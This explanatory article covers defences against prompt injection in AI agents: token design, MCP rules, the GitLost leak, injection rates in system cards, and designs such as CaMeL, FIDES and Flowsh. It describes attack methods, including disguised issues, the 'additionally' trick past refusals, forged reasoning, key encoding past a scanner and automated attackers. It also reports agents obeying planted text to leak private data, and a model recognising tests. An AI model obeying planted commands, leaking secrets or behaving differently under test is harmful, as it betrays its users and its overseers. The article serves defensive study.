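Until June 2026, owners of GitHub Agentic Workflows had to create and store a personal access token. GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026) announced that owners could instead use the temporary token that GitHub Actions creates for each job. Organisations can also have the agent's AI usage billed to them directly through this token.

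An expiring token offers more protection when a separate job posts the agent's output. Suppose an agent finds its job's token and copies it into a proposed comment. The token expires when the agent's job ends, and the other job posts the comment only after that, so the attacker receives a token that no longer works. Expiry wouldn't help if the agent could send the token straight to an attacker's server, where a program could use it within seconds.

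Another approach is to give the agent a key with few permissions. OpenAI lets developers run an agent's commands on machines they manage, which need a key to connect to OpenAI's service. OpenAI advises giving those machines a key that can only make this connection, and keeping the more powerful application key elsewhere. Code that the agent runs may be able to read the connection key, but nobody can use that key to run models or open stored secrets.

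### What the MCP specification requires

Developers who connect agents to other services without GitHub's gateway can follow the token rules in the Model Context Protocol. The current version took effect on 28 July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

An MCP server often has to contact another service, such as a code host. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the server from forwarding the token it received from the application and requires a separate token for the other service. The server must also check that every token it receives was issued for it. To make this check possible, Model Context Protocol requires the application to specify the intended server when it requests a token. A token stolen from one server therefore shouldn't work on another.

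Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains the ban partly by what happens when servers forward tokens. The service that receives a forwarded token may be unable to tell which program made the request, and its logs may name the wrong one. A thief could also use such a server to fetch data with a stolen token.

The rules on scopes, the named permissions attached to a token, are weaker. An application "should" request only the scopes it needs, and tokens "should" be short-lived, but neither is required. If a server doesn't specify which scopes a request needs, the application requests every scope on the server's published list. That list should contain only the scopes needed for basic use, but the guide lists publishing every possible scope as a common mistake.

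In that situation, the guide relies on the user and the service that issues the token to decide which permissions are appropriate. This is a weak safeguard because users approve nearly all of Claude Code's permission prompts. The rules also don't cover MCP servers that run on the user's machine and take their credentials from environment variables.

A server that followed all these rules could still leak data. In the Supabase demonstration, the developer had permission to read the table of keys. A server with a correctly issued token for that developer would have run the same query, because the rules restrict who may use a token, not who prompted the request.

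### GitLost

In July 2026 the security company Noma demonstrated an attack called GitLost, in which a GitHub Agentic Workflow published a private file. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that the workflow started when an issue was assigned to someone. The workflow could comment on the issue and read other repositories in the organisation, including private ones.

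Noma's researchers opened an issue in a public repository and disguised it as a request from a sales executive. After GitHub's automation assigned the issue, the agent read the README files of one public and one private repository and posted their contents in a public comment. The researchers found that adding the word "additionally" to their instructions made the model comply instead of refusing.

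According to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), the agent used the workflow's normal tool for adding comments. The leak therefore went through a route the owner had approved. Nobody reported that a key escaped, and a search for secrets had nothing to find because a README isn't a credential. Invariant had demonstrated much the same leak through GitHub's MCP server fourteen months earlier.

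The owner's settings made GitLost possible. GitHub says a workflow can read other repositories only if the owner supplies a personal access token that covers them. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) describes the workflow as misconfigured, and giving that access to an agent that answered strangers in public was certainly a poor choice. But GitHub also promotes work across repositories. Its June announcement quotes a customer, Carvana, praising the product for changes that span several repositories.

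GitHub's documentation describes a filter that should make such attacks harder. In public repositories, it hides text written by anyone who isn't an owner, member or collaborator when the agent fetches that text through the MCP gateway. But the issue that starts a workflow can reach the agent through the earlier cleaning job instead, which may be how the planted text got through. Noma could also have turned the filter off. Neither SiliconANGLE nor InfoQ explains how the text got past the filter.

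The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports Noma's view that code can't fix the flaw. That may be true of the model's tendency to follow planted text, but ordinary software could stop an agent that has read a private repository from posting in a public one. GitHub said in March that it would add controls based on whether a repository is public or private. Its developers have since worked on a rule for data moving from private to public repositories, and owners can relax that rule.

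There is little other public evidence on how well the design works. GitHub's March article and its documentation don't report how often the protections stop an attack, and GitLost tested only one configuration. Microsoft's research on Claude Code's action offers some indirect support for keeping keys in a separate container, because the file-reading tool that exposed the key in that case could not have read a key held only in another container.

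### The cost of these restrictions

GitHub says that separating writes adds one extra job. The check by a second model adds another job and more AI usage, but GitHub doesn't say how long either job takes. Few people would mind if a reply to a bug report arrived a minute later. The delay matters more when the agent needs to see the result of a change, because it can't open a pull request, watch the project's tests fail and correct its work in the same run.

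Setting up a workflow also takes longer because the owner has to list every kind of change the agent may propose and every site it needs. A missing site can make an otherwise correct build fail. In public projects, the filter on strangers' text also prevents the agent from comparing a new bug report with earlier ones it isn't allowed to read. Owners can relax the filter, but that lets more planted text reach the agent.

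Coding agents also tend to break in an empty container because they expect compilers and other tools. GitHub therefore lets the agent read the runner's files but not change most of them, and it hides selected folders. This protects credentials only if GitHub and the owner hide every place that contains one. GitHub says custom steps and integrations need separate review because the owner might add a step that saves a credential somewhere the agent can read.

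These restrictions are easiest to accept for an agent that only reads issues and writes replies. An agent that has to test code against a paid cloud service needs a way to use that service's key, so the owner has to set up another proxy and work out which requests the tests need, including any that could run up a large bill or delete data.

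## How often current models obey planted commands

Models have improved a great deal, but they don't ignore planted text reliably enough for owners to skip much of the work that GitHub Agentic Workflows requires. In one of OpenAI's 2026 tests, its model followed about one planted command in 500. Tenet reported in June that its false Sentry errors succeeded 85 percent of the time. The tests differ too much to compare directly, and how much protection a low rate gives depends on how many tries an attacker gets and what one success exposes.

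### Training a model to rank its instructions

Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks text by its source. The operator's standing instructions come first, the user's request second, and text in tool results last. The model should use tool results as information without following any instructions they contain. Ye and colleagues credit the training method to a 2024 proposal by Wallace and colleagues.

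To teach a model the ranking, a developer gives it practice tasks in which the sources conflict. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a web page that contains a command to upload a file. The training software rewards the model for writing the summary without uploading the file, which makes that behaviour more likely. It shouldn't reward the model for refusing to read the page, or the model would learn to avoid attacks by not doing the task.

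OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated version of this training. GPT-Red is a model that writes an attack, receives another model's response, and tries again. In each scenario, it controlled one source of text, such as part of a file or the output of a tool. OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red when an attack worked, and rewarded the defending models when they resisted and still finished their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The Hacker News (2026) lists sample attacks that include stealing AWS credentials, uploading a credentials file and forwarding an API key.

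Ranking the sources doesn't settle every case. A developer who asks an agent to fix an issue usually wants it to do much of what the issue's author suggests, and in Tenet's attack the planted command looked like the repair the developer had requested. The model has to judge whether a step serves the user's request, and an attacker can try to mislead it.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the most effective attacks to social engineering, in which a criminal tricks an employee into giving access. One attack that outside researchers reported in 2025 resembled an ordinary work email about a restructuring and worked on ChatGPT half the time in testing. OpenAI says filters that sort incoming text into safe and malicious usually miss such messages, because spotting them is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

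### Rates in the 2026 system cards

A system card is a developer's report on a model and the safety tests run on it. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's February 2026 figures, which show how much the number of attempts matters. *Prompt Injection Robustness* summarises the company's April card, and Digital Applied (2026) summarises its June card.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) separates indirect prompt injection from direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the operator. Astra resisted 99.99 percent of the direct attacks, but the indirect figure is the one that applies to planted tickets and issues. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the earlier model's rates.

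| Model and month | Test | Attacker | Attempts | Extra safeguards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Operating a computer | Adaptive | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Operating a computer | Adaptive | Up to 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Operating a computer | Adaptive | Up to 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Operating a computer | Adaptive | 1 | Off | About 0.4% |
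| Claude Fable 5, June | Coding | Adaptive | 200 per scenario | Unclear | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | Indirect attacks | GPT-Red | Average per attempt | Not stated | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Indirect attacks | GPT-Red | Average per attempt | Not stated | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Coding, tools and computer use | Fixed set of 1,810 attacks | Up to 15 | On | 8.5% |

An adaptive attacker changes the attack after seeing how the model or its defences respond. The fixed set in the last row came from competitions run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems. People wrote those attacks months before Astra's release, so the attacks weren't adapted to it. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate on the same set was 27.0 percent.

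Readers can't use the rates in different rows to rank the companies, because each company used its own scenarios and counted success differently. A single row can also be ambiguous. If Fable 5's 0.41 percent is the share of individual attempts that worked, an attacker with 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 56 percent of the time. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, the model is far more secure.

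Extra safeguards greatly reduced successful attacks on the weaker models. In Anthropic's browser tests, attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded 80.41 percent of the time without them and 7.43 percent with them. Mythos Preview failed in one of 148 cases without safeguards and in none with them. But even if those cases fairly represent what attackers would try, zero failures in 148 is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2 percent.

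An owner also has to check which model the agent uses. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports a result equivalent to a 2.87 percent failure rate for Astra's sibling, GPT-6 Sol. If OpenAI used the same tests for both models, that is almost fourteen times Astra's rate. Switching from Astra to GPT-6 Sol may therefore weaken the agent's defence even if its permissions stay the same.

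Newer models aren't always more resistant to planted commands. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, scored between Opus 4.8 and the older Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use safety tests, though it achieved the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark. Anthropic and OpenAI both released newer models in November, so the table doesn't cover their latest ones. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found regressions in resistance to jailbreaks, a related weakness, while preparing its November models. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, which makes it harder to know whether good results will carry over to ordinary use.

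Google's models offer less to compare because the model card for Gemini 3, since replaced by Gemini 4, gave no absolute success rates for prompt injection, according to VentureBeat.

### Recognising a speaker by style

In March 2026, Ye and colleagues offered an explanation for why models can score well on such tests and still fail against a new attack. A model might resist a planted command either because it correctly identifies the text as a tool result or because the command resembles attacks it saw in training. Identifying the text as a tool result would work against any wording, but recognizing familiar attacks could fail when the wording changes.

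The researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to identify which source's markers surrounded a passage. They put identical passages inside the markers for different sources, so the probes could learn only the effect of the markers.

The researchers then took 200 real conversations and put the users' messages inside markers for tool results. The markers had only a small effect. In all four models they examined, the probes still gave an average probability of 76 to 88 percent that the text was a user's, and the probability that it was a tool result never exceeded 20 percent.

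In a separate experiment, researchers gave an agent a shell and a local file of secrets, and asked it to summarise a web page. The page contained a hidden command, written as if by the user, to send the file to an outside server. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the agent uploaded the file.

The six models were all OpenAI's: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini and three versions of GPT-5. In a run of 100 attacks, the ordinary command worked 0 to 2 percent of the time on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where it worked 26 percent of the time. When the researchers added text that imitated the model's own reasoning and concluded that the upload was acceptable, the success rate rose to between 56 and 70 percent on all six models.

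In a related test with harmful chat requests, forged reasoning worked about as well with absurd justifications as with plausible ones. When another model rewrote the forgeries to keep the argument but remove the characteristic style, the success rate fell from 61 to 10 percent, which is good evidence that style caused much of the effect.

The researchers also tried 1,000 times to get an agent to send out a file, framing the same command in 212 ways. They scored how strongly the model represented the command as the user's words. Attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time in the group with the lowest scores and 70 percent in the group with the highest. The score could therefore be used to estimate an attack's chance of success before the model writes anything, which might help developers build a detector.

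These models are older and mostly smaller than the ones in the table, and the probes covered only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. OpenAI has also trained its newer models against a very similar trick. An early version of GPT-Red found direct attacks that use forged reasoning. These attacks worked more than 95 percent of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10 percent of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. Ye and colleagues would probably call this another memorised attack. The lower rate alone can't show whether they are right, but repeating their probe experiments on a newer model could.

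### Attackers who respond to the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. They ranged from reminders in the prompt, similar to Supabase's warnings around tool results, to separate detectors and specially trained models. The study used automated searches and human testers to adapt its attacks to each defence, whereas designers often test against a fixed list of known attacks. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero.

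The order of play explains much of the difference, because a released defence stays the same until its next update while attackers keep adapting.

AI companies have since addressed part of this criticism. Anthropic now tests its models against adaptive attackers in coding, computer use and web browsing, and pays outsiders for successful attacks through a live bug bounty. OpenAI uses an adaptive attacker during training. In a copy of an earlier competition, OpenAI's automated attacker GPT-Red successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human testers.

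OpenAI also says the training didn't reduce GPT-5.6's general abilities or make it refuse more legitimate requests, which suggests the model doesn't resist attacks simply by doing less.

But low rates against GPT-Red are weaker evidence than they appear, because its attacks helped train the models. OpenAI tested some of them in scenarios it had kept out of training, and the resistance carried over, but it may not carry over to a different kind of attacker. Astra's result on Gray Swan's set is useful because the attacks came from outside. The most convincing answer to the October study would be a test that gave outsiders plenty of time and a good reward for adapting their attacks to a current model. Anthropic's bug bounty is close to such a test.

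### From one attempt to many

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and one attempt doesn't affect another. An attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Attempts | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63.4% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 99.996% |

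If each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of working, an attacker needs 693 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. At 1 percent, the attacker needs 69. A stranger could make these attempts by opening issues on a project whose agent answers every issue, though the maintainers would probably notice hundreds of odd ones.

Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula can be far off. For Opus 4.6, which had a single-attempt rate of 17.8 percent, it predicts that attacks succeed more than 99 percent of the time within 25 attempts. Anthropic measured 78.6 percent after 200. This is probably because the average combines scenarios in which the model is easy to mislead with others in which it almost never fails. In an extreme case, an average of 1 percent could come from a model that always fails in one scenario and never fails in 99 others, so repeating the attack wouldn't raise the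 success rate.

The formula can also make an attacker look weaker than they are. An attacker who learns from each failure will have a better chance on the next attempt, and can also practise elsewhere. When OpenAI attacked an AI-run vending machine in its own office, GPT-Red refined its attacks on a simulation before using them on the real system. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered a new item worth over $100 to sell for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. An owner who counted only the attempts on the real machine would have missed most of the work behind the attack.

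If thousands of companies use the same model in a similar way, a planted command that works against one of them may work against many with the same wording.

### Whether a low rate is low enough

For everyday use, a rate like Astra's 0.21 percent may well be acceptable, because it applies only to text that contains an attack, and most of the text an agent reads contains none. If a developer's agent read ten planted commands a year, each with a 0.2 percent chance of working, the developer could expect one success in about 50 years. Even if the true rate were ten times higher, the developer might reasonably accept the risk to save hours every week, provided the agent could reach only a test database and one repository.

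A required failure rate of zero would rule out human staff as well as agents. In Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts, most testers failed to reject a dangerous command. Callers also sometimes deceive customer service staff, and companies manage that risk by limiting refunds and checking unusual requests. OpenAI recommends treating agents in much the same way.

But the risk is different with an administrator's key. The attacker needs only one success and may lose nothing by failing. On a public project, the attacker also decides how much planted text the agent receives, so it doesn't help that most issues are harmless. A refund limit caps the loss from one deceived employee, but someone with an administrator's key may be able to copy every customer's records, and the company can't recover those copies by cancelling the key afterwards.

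To keep the chance of a leak below 1 percent over 1,000 independent attempts, the success rate would have to be below about 0.001 percent, or one in 100,000. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about 300,000 attempts with no successes. The result would apply only to the kinds of attack tested, and an attacker could try others.

Every rate developers have reported for obeying planted commands is too high for an agent that reads strangers' text and holds a broad credential, so its owner needs to give it a narrower one. Better models then make the remaining risk easier to accept.

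OpenAI supplements training with a check in ChatGPT called Safe Url, which looks for information from a conversation that the agent is about to send to a third party. When it finds some, it either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way. Safe Url still has to recognise sensitive information, whereas designs such as CaMeL track where each piece of data came from.

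## CaMeL and the separation of instructions from data

CaMeL is an agent design that splits work between two models and uses ordinary software to control the tools. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, published it in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. The design doesn't rely on a model to recognise a planted command. A stranger's text can supply values for a task, as a customer supplies a surname to a parameterised query, but it can't add steps.

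### Two models and an interpreter

The idea of using two models comes from Willison's April 2023 proposal. A planner model (the paper's "privileged" model) receives the user's request and decides which tools to use, but never reads untrusted text. A reader model (the "quarantined" model) reads that text but has no tools. The reader's answer goes into a named variable, and the planner can specify how to use it without seeing its contents.

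Debenedetti and colleagues found a gap in this arrangement, and Willison (2025) explains it with their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an agent to send Bob a document and says that his address is in some meeting notes. The planner decides to look up the address and send the document there. But an attacker who can edit the notes could plant text that makes the reader return a different address. The agent would then take all the right steps and still send the document to the attacker.

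CaMeL closes this gap by tracking values. The planner writes the whole task as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program step by step and is the only component that can call the tools. When the program needs something from untrusted text, it calls the reader and specifies the form of the answer, such as an email address.

The interpreter also tags each value with its sources and the people who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, but unlike Hardy's capabilities, they don't grant access to anything. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small Python function that allows or refuses the call based on the tool, its arguments and their tags. In Bob's case, the policy might allow the document to be sent to an address the user already trusts and require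 the user's approval for any other address.

### The support tickets again

Suppose the developer in the Supabase demonstration used an agent built this way and asked it to summarise the open tickets and acknowledge each one. The planner might write this program, in which the tool names are invented:

```python
tickets = list_tickets(status="open")
for ticket in tickets:
    summary = reader("Summarise the customer's problem.", ticket.text)
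    show_developer(summary)
    post_reply(ticket.id, f"We are looking into this: {summary}")
```

One ticket contains an instruction to read the `integration_tokens` table and post its contents. In the original attack, the model responded by writing a new query. With CaMeL, the planner finishes the program before the interpreter fetches any ticket. Only the reader receives the attacker's words, and it can only return text. If it returns a database query, the interpreter stores the query as the value of `summary` and posts it as text. The program never reads the table of keys, so the agent never obtains them and can't leak them.

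Some tasks do need the private table. Suppose a customer asks whether their connection to another service is working, and the developer tells the agent to check and reply:

```python
ticket = get_ticket(214)
rows = read_table("integration_tokens")
answer = reader("Is this customer's connection active?", ticket.text, rows)
post_reply(ticket.id, answer)
```

The reader now receives the customer's text and the keys together, so a planted command could make it return a key as its answer. Every step was in the original program, and separating the two models wouldn't prevent the leak. The tags can. Both the customer and the developer may read the ticket, but only the developer may read the rows. A value made from both sources is open only to people who may read both:

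Readers(answer) = {customer, developer} ∩ {developer} = {developer}

The owner's policy for replies could be:

```python
def allow_post_reply(ticket, text):
    return ticket.customer in readers(text)
```

The interpreter blocks the answer from being posted because the customer isn't among its permitted readers. The policy never examines the wording, so the attacker gains nothing by having the reader encode the key. Encoding did get a key past the scanner around GitHub's Copilot agent. But the policy also blocks an accurate "yes, it's active", because that answer has the same tags. The developer could make the task possible by adding a tool that returns only the connection's status and marking its result as readable by the customer.

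### What the guarantee covers

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the guarantee in two parts. The agent's tool calls stay within a program determined by the user's request and other trusted information, and every call must satisfy the owner's policies. Untrusted text can still influence which branch of the program runs. If the program issues a refund whenever a customer reports a broken item, a false report will trigger one.

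The guarantee depends on the user's request being trustworthy and on the tools, tags and policies being correct. A developer who pastes a stranger's message into the request exposes the planner to that message.

CaMeL doesn't guarantee a truthful summary. Without triggering any unauthorised tool call, the attacker's ticket could make the model that reads it describe an urgent fault as solved, and the developer might then ignore the fault.

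A planner can also give an attacker too much control by writing a program with too many branches. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports this from a rerun of CaMeL on a task that told the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. The planner wrote a loop with a branch for every tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose which tools to call. With policies turned off, two attacks succeeded this way.

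Garby and colleagues also found faults in CaMeL's software. When a program inserted untrusted text into a fixed sentence, as the acknowledgement above does, the interpreter tagged the result as trusted, so a policy that relied on the tag could allow a call it should refuse. They also found subtler leaks, in which a program reveals a secret by leaving a variable unchanged, because CaMeL marks the variable as secret only when the program changes it. These are errors in one implementation. Garby and colleagues built another interpreter and used the proof checker Lean to prove that its tracking is correct.

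The guarantee can also fail when several CaMeL agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues planted a command in a database of job applicants, then asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of some applicants on Slack. The coordinator put the summary into a message to a second agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request. The second agent's planner therefore read the planted command and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider, even though each agent had followed CaMeL's rules. The researchers propose sending the instruction and the data separately, so that the second agent's planner sees only the instruction.

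### Tasks completed and attacks blocked

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks involving office work, Slack messages, banking and travel. AgentDojo combines these tasks with planted commands to make several hundred attack cases. In the latest version of the paper, CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84 percent for an agent without a defence. The first version reported 67 percent for CaMeL. CaMeL typically used a little under three times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

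According to Garby and colleagues, two attacks counted as successes in the original tests. In one, the user asked the agent to make a payment according to a document that the attacker had changed. Debenedetti and colleagues consider this outside what CaMeL is meant to prevent. In the other, the agent quoted a hotel review word for word, and AgentDojo's automatic check wrongly counted the quotation as following the attacker's instructions.

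Later tests confirm CaMeL's security but suggest that it limits ordinary work more than earlier results showed. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a run in which CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's published code to their setup, which may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage.

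Garby and colleagues ran the 16 banking tasks three times with each of two models. CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs with one model and 34 with the other when its policies were off, but 18 with each when they were on. Five of 622 completed attack runs succeeded without policies, and none succeeded with them. On this test, the policies prevented few additional attacks and nearly halved the number of banking runs completed. They would matter more against an attacker who knew the agent's usual programs and tried to corrupt the values in them.

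Better models should reduce some of the drop in task completion that CaMeL causes. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without policies on AssetOpsBench, in which a coordinating agent delegates work to four specialised ones. Adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. A stronger model is better at writing a complete program before it has seen any data, but it still can't finish a task that requires a transfer the policy forbids.

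Somebody also has to write and maintain those policies. Willison is nervous about any system that expects ordinary users to do this, and admits to struggling with Amazon's permission settings after two decades in application security. Policies that are too strict lead to approval fatigue.

CaMeLoT, which Nikolaou and colleagues built on top of CaMeL, checks some rules against the whole program before it runs. For example, a rule might require approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL alone would block an unapproved disconnection only when the program reached that step, perhaps after a long investigation. CaMeLoT can reject the program at the start and report the missing approval to the planner. Someone still has to supply the rules, and CaMeLoT's simplified treatment of loops can make it reject safe programs.

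### Two simpler designs

An owner may not need a design as elaborate as CaMeL's, the most complex of the six that Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The researchers doubt that current models can make an all-purpose agent reliably safe, so they recommend building agents for particular jobs.

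In the simplest design, the action selector, the model only chooses from a list of prepared actions and never sees the results. If a developer asks for the latest tickets, the software displays them directly from the database. Instructions planted in a ticket can't mislead the model because it doesn't read them. But the model also can't summarise the ticket or draft a reply, and a programmer has to prepare every action in advance. This design suits a customer service chatbot that links people to their last order or the page for changing a password.

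In the second design, plan-then-execute, the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any data, though it can use what it reads to fill in the details. A ticket agent might commit to listing the tickets and posting one reply. A planted ticket couldn't add a query for the keys, but it could change the reply, perhaps to include details from another customer's ticket. Even harmless-looking steps can be dangerous. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant allowed only to find and move files, which an attacker could use to put private files on a public drive.

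Plan-then-execute is adequate when none of the planned tools can do much harm, such as when the agent lists tickets and shows the developer a summary. CaMeL is worth its extra overhead when the same task needs both private data and a way to send data out.

A database agent can also work without a model reading the query results. The model writes the query and the code to chart the results, and ordinary software runs both, so text planted in the rows never reaches a model. However, the agent can't notice when the rows don't answer the question, so the user has to check and ask again.

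### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

All these designs work best when the model can decide the steps before reading the data. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that a system with a separate planner and reader can't solve a task whose required actions appear only in untrusted data.

Coding tasks are often hard to plan in advance because each step depends on the result of the last. Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a failing test. The agent runs the test, reads the error, opens the file it names and finds that the fault lies in a library. It then reads the library's documentation and tries a change, which produces a different error. A planner could write a program with branches for the errors it expects, but the agent is most useful when nobody expected the error.

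For coding agents, the safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider has a reader convert outside documentation into a strict list of functions, for example with names of no more than 30 characters. A planted command is unlikely to survive this conversion, but the agent also loses the explanations and examples that programmers often open documentation to find.

### Letting the agent read and then limiting it

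An agent using Microsoft's FIDES can choose to read untrusted text and plan its next step accordingly, rather than follow a fixed program (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, 2026). FIDES then marks everything in the agent's context as untrusted, which restricts what the agent may do afterwards.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced an experimental version of FIDES in May for Agent Framework, the company's software for building agents. In its example, an agent that sorts GitHub issues reads a planted command and obeys it by opening a file of secrets. FIDES lets the agent read the file but marks the context as private. When the agent then tries to post a public comment, FIDES blocks the call or asks the user, so the agent can't publish the secrets without permission.

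The protection depends on correct labels, and in this version a tool the developer forgets to label counts as trusted and public. The untrusted mark normally lasts for the rest of the run, so a single issue filed by a stranger can restrict a long session of unrelated work.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes optional labels in GitHub's MCP server and experimental support for them in Copilot CLI. The server labels content from public repositories as untrusted and public, and content from private ones as trusted and private. An agent that had read both would need approval before posting publicly, which would have interrupted the leak Invariant Labs demonstrated. But Copilot CLI applies these rules only to some of the GitHub server's tools, and not to other servers. Trusting everything in a private repository is also risky, since it may contain copied customer emails or outside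 code.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual tests exaggerate how much such defences limit an agent, because they compare it with an undefended agent that acts freely. Real products often make even an undefended agent ask before doing anything important, so the researchers count how many approvals an agent needs. Their agent, Prudentia, runs on FIDES but takes its policies into account when planning. It can also ask the user to vouch for a text. If a trusted colleague emails a list of ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving each job. On AgentDojo, Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES alone. However, a user who vouches for an email without noticing a planted command also approves that command.

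*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of tracking to the shell, which most coding agents need. Predicting which files a shell command will read or change is hard, so Flowsh watches the command as it runs and combines the labels of every file the command opens and every site it contacts. Flowsh holds file changes in a temporary layer until the command finishes, then applies them if the policy allows. It checks web requests before they leave, because nobody can take back data that a server has received.

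The researchers tested Flowsh in November 2026 with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks and the 89 shell tasks of Terminal-Bench. In the first three rows of the table, each system requested approval for any action it couldn't guarantee was safe.

| Protection | Office tasks completed | Approvals per completed task | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Approvals per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval only | 96.1% | 6.7 | 77.5% | 9.7 |
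| Sandbox based on Claude Code's settings | 76.5% | 5.7 | 64.4% | 10.0 |
| Flowsh with approval | 88.2% | 1.2 | 67.8% | 0.4 |
| Flowsh with nobody to ask | 58.8% | 0 | 61.8% | 0 |

The researchers tested the worst case by letting the attacker dictate the model's output once the model had read the planted text. With no person available to ask, Flowsh blocked all 40 attacks that reached the model. An agent with no restrictions failed in all 51 attacks.

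At least for shell work, this security added much less overhead than one would expect from CaMeL's results, which ranged from 77 to 30 percent. Flowsh took 17 to 34 percent longer than an unrestricted agent and used 17 to 55 percent more tokens. It failed some tasks because they needed a server to keep running, and Flowsh stops every program a command has started when that command ends.

When no one was available to give approval in the office tasks, Flowsh completed every run in which all the data was trusted and every run that combined untrusted text with public data. It completed only 6 of the 27 runs that combined untrusted text with private data. When someone could give approval, it completed 21 of those 27.

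The approver in these tests was a program that always made the right decision, unlike most of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment. Flowsh requests approval much less often and can list the files or sites involved, which might help people pay attention, but Kim and colleagues haven't tested this yet.
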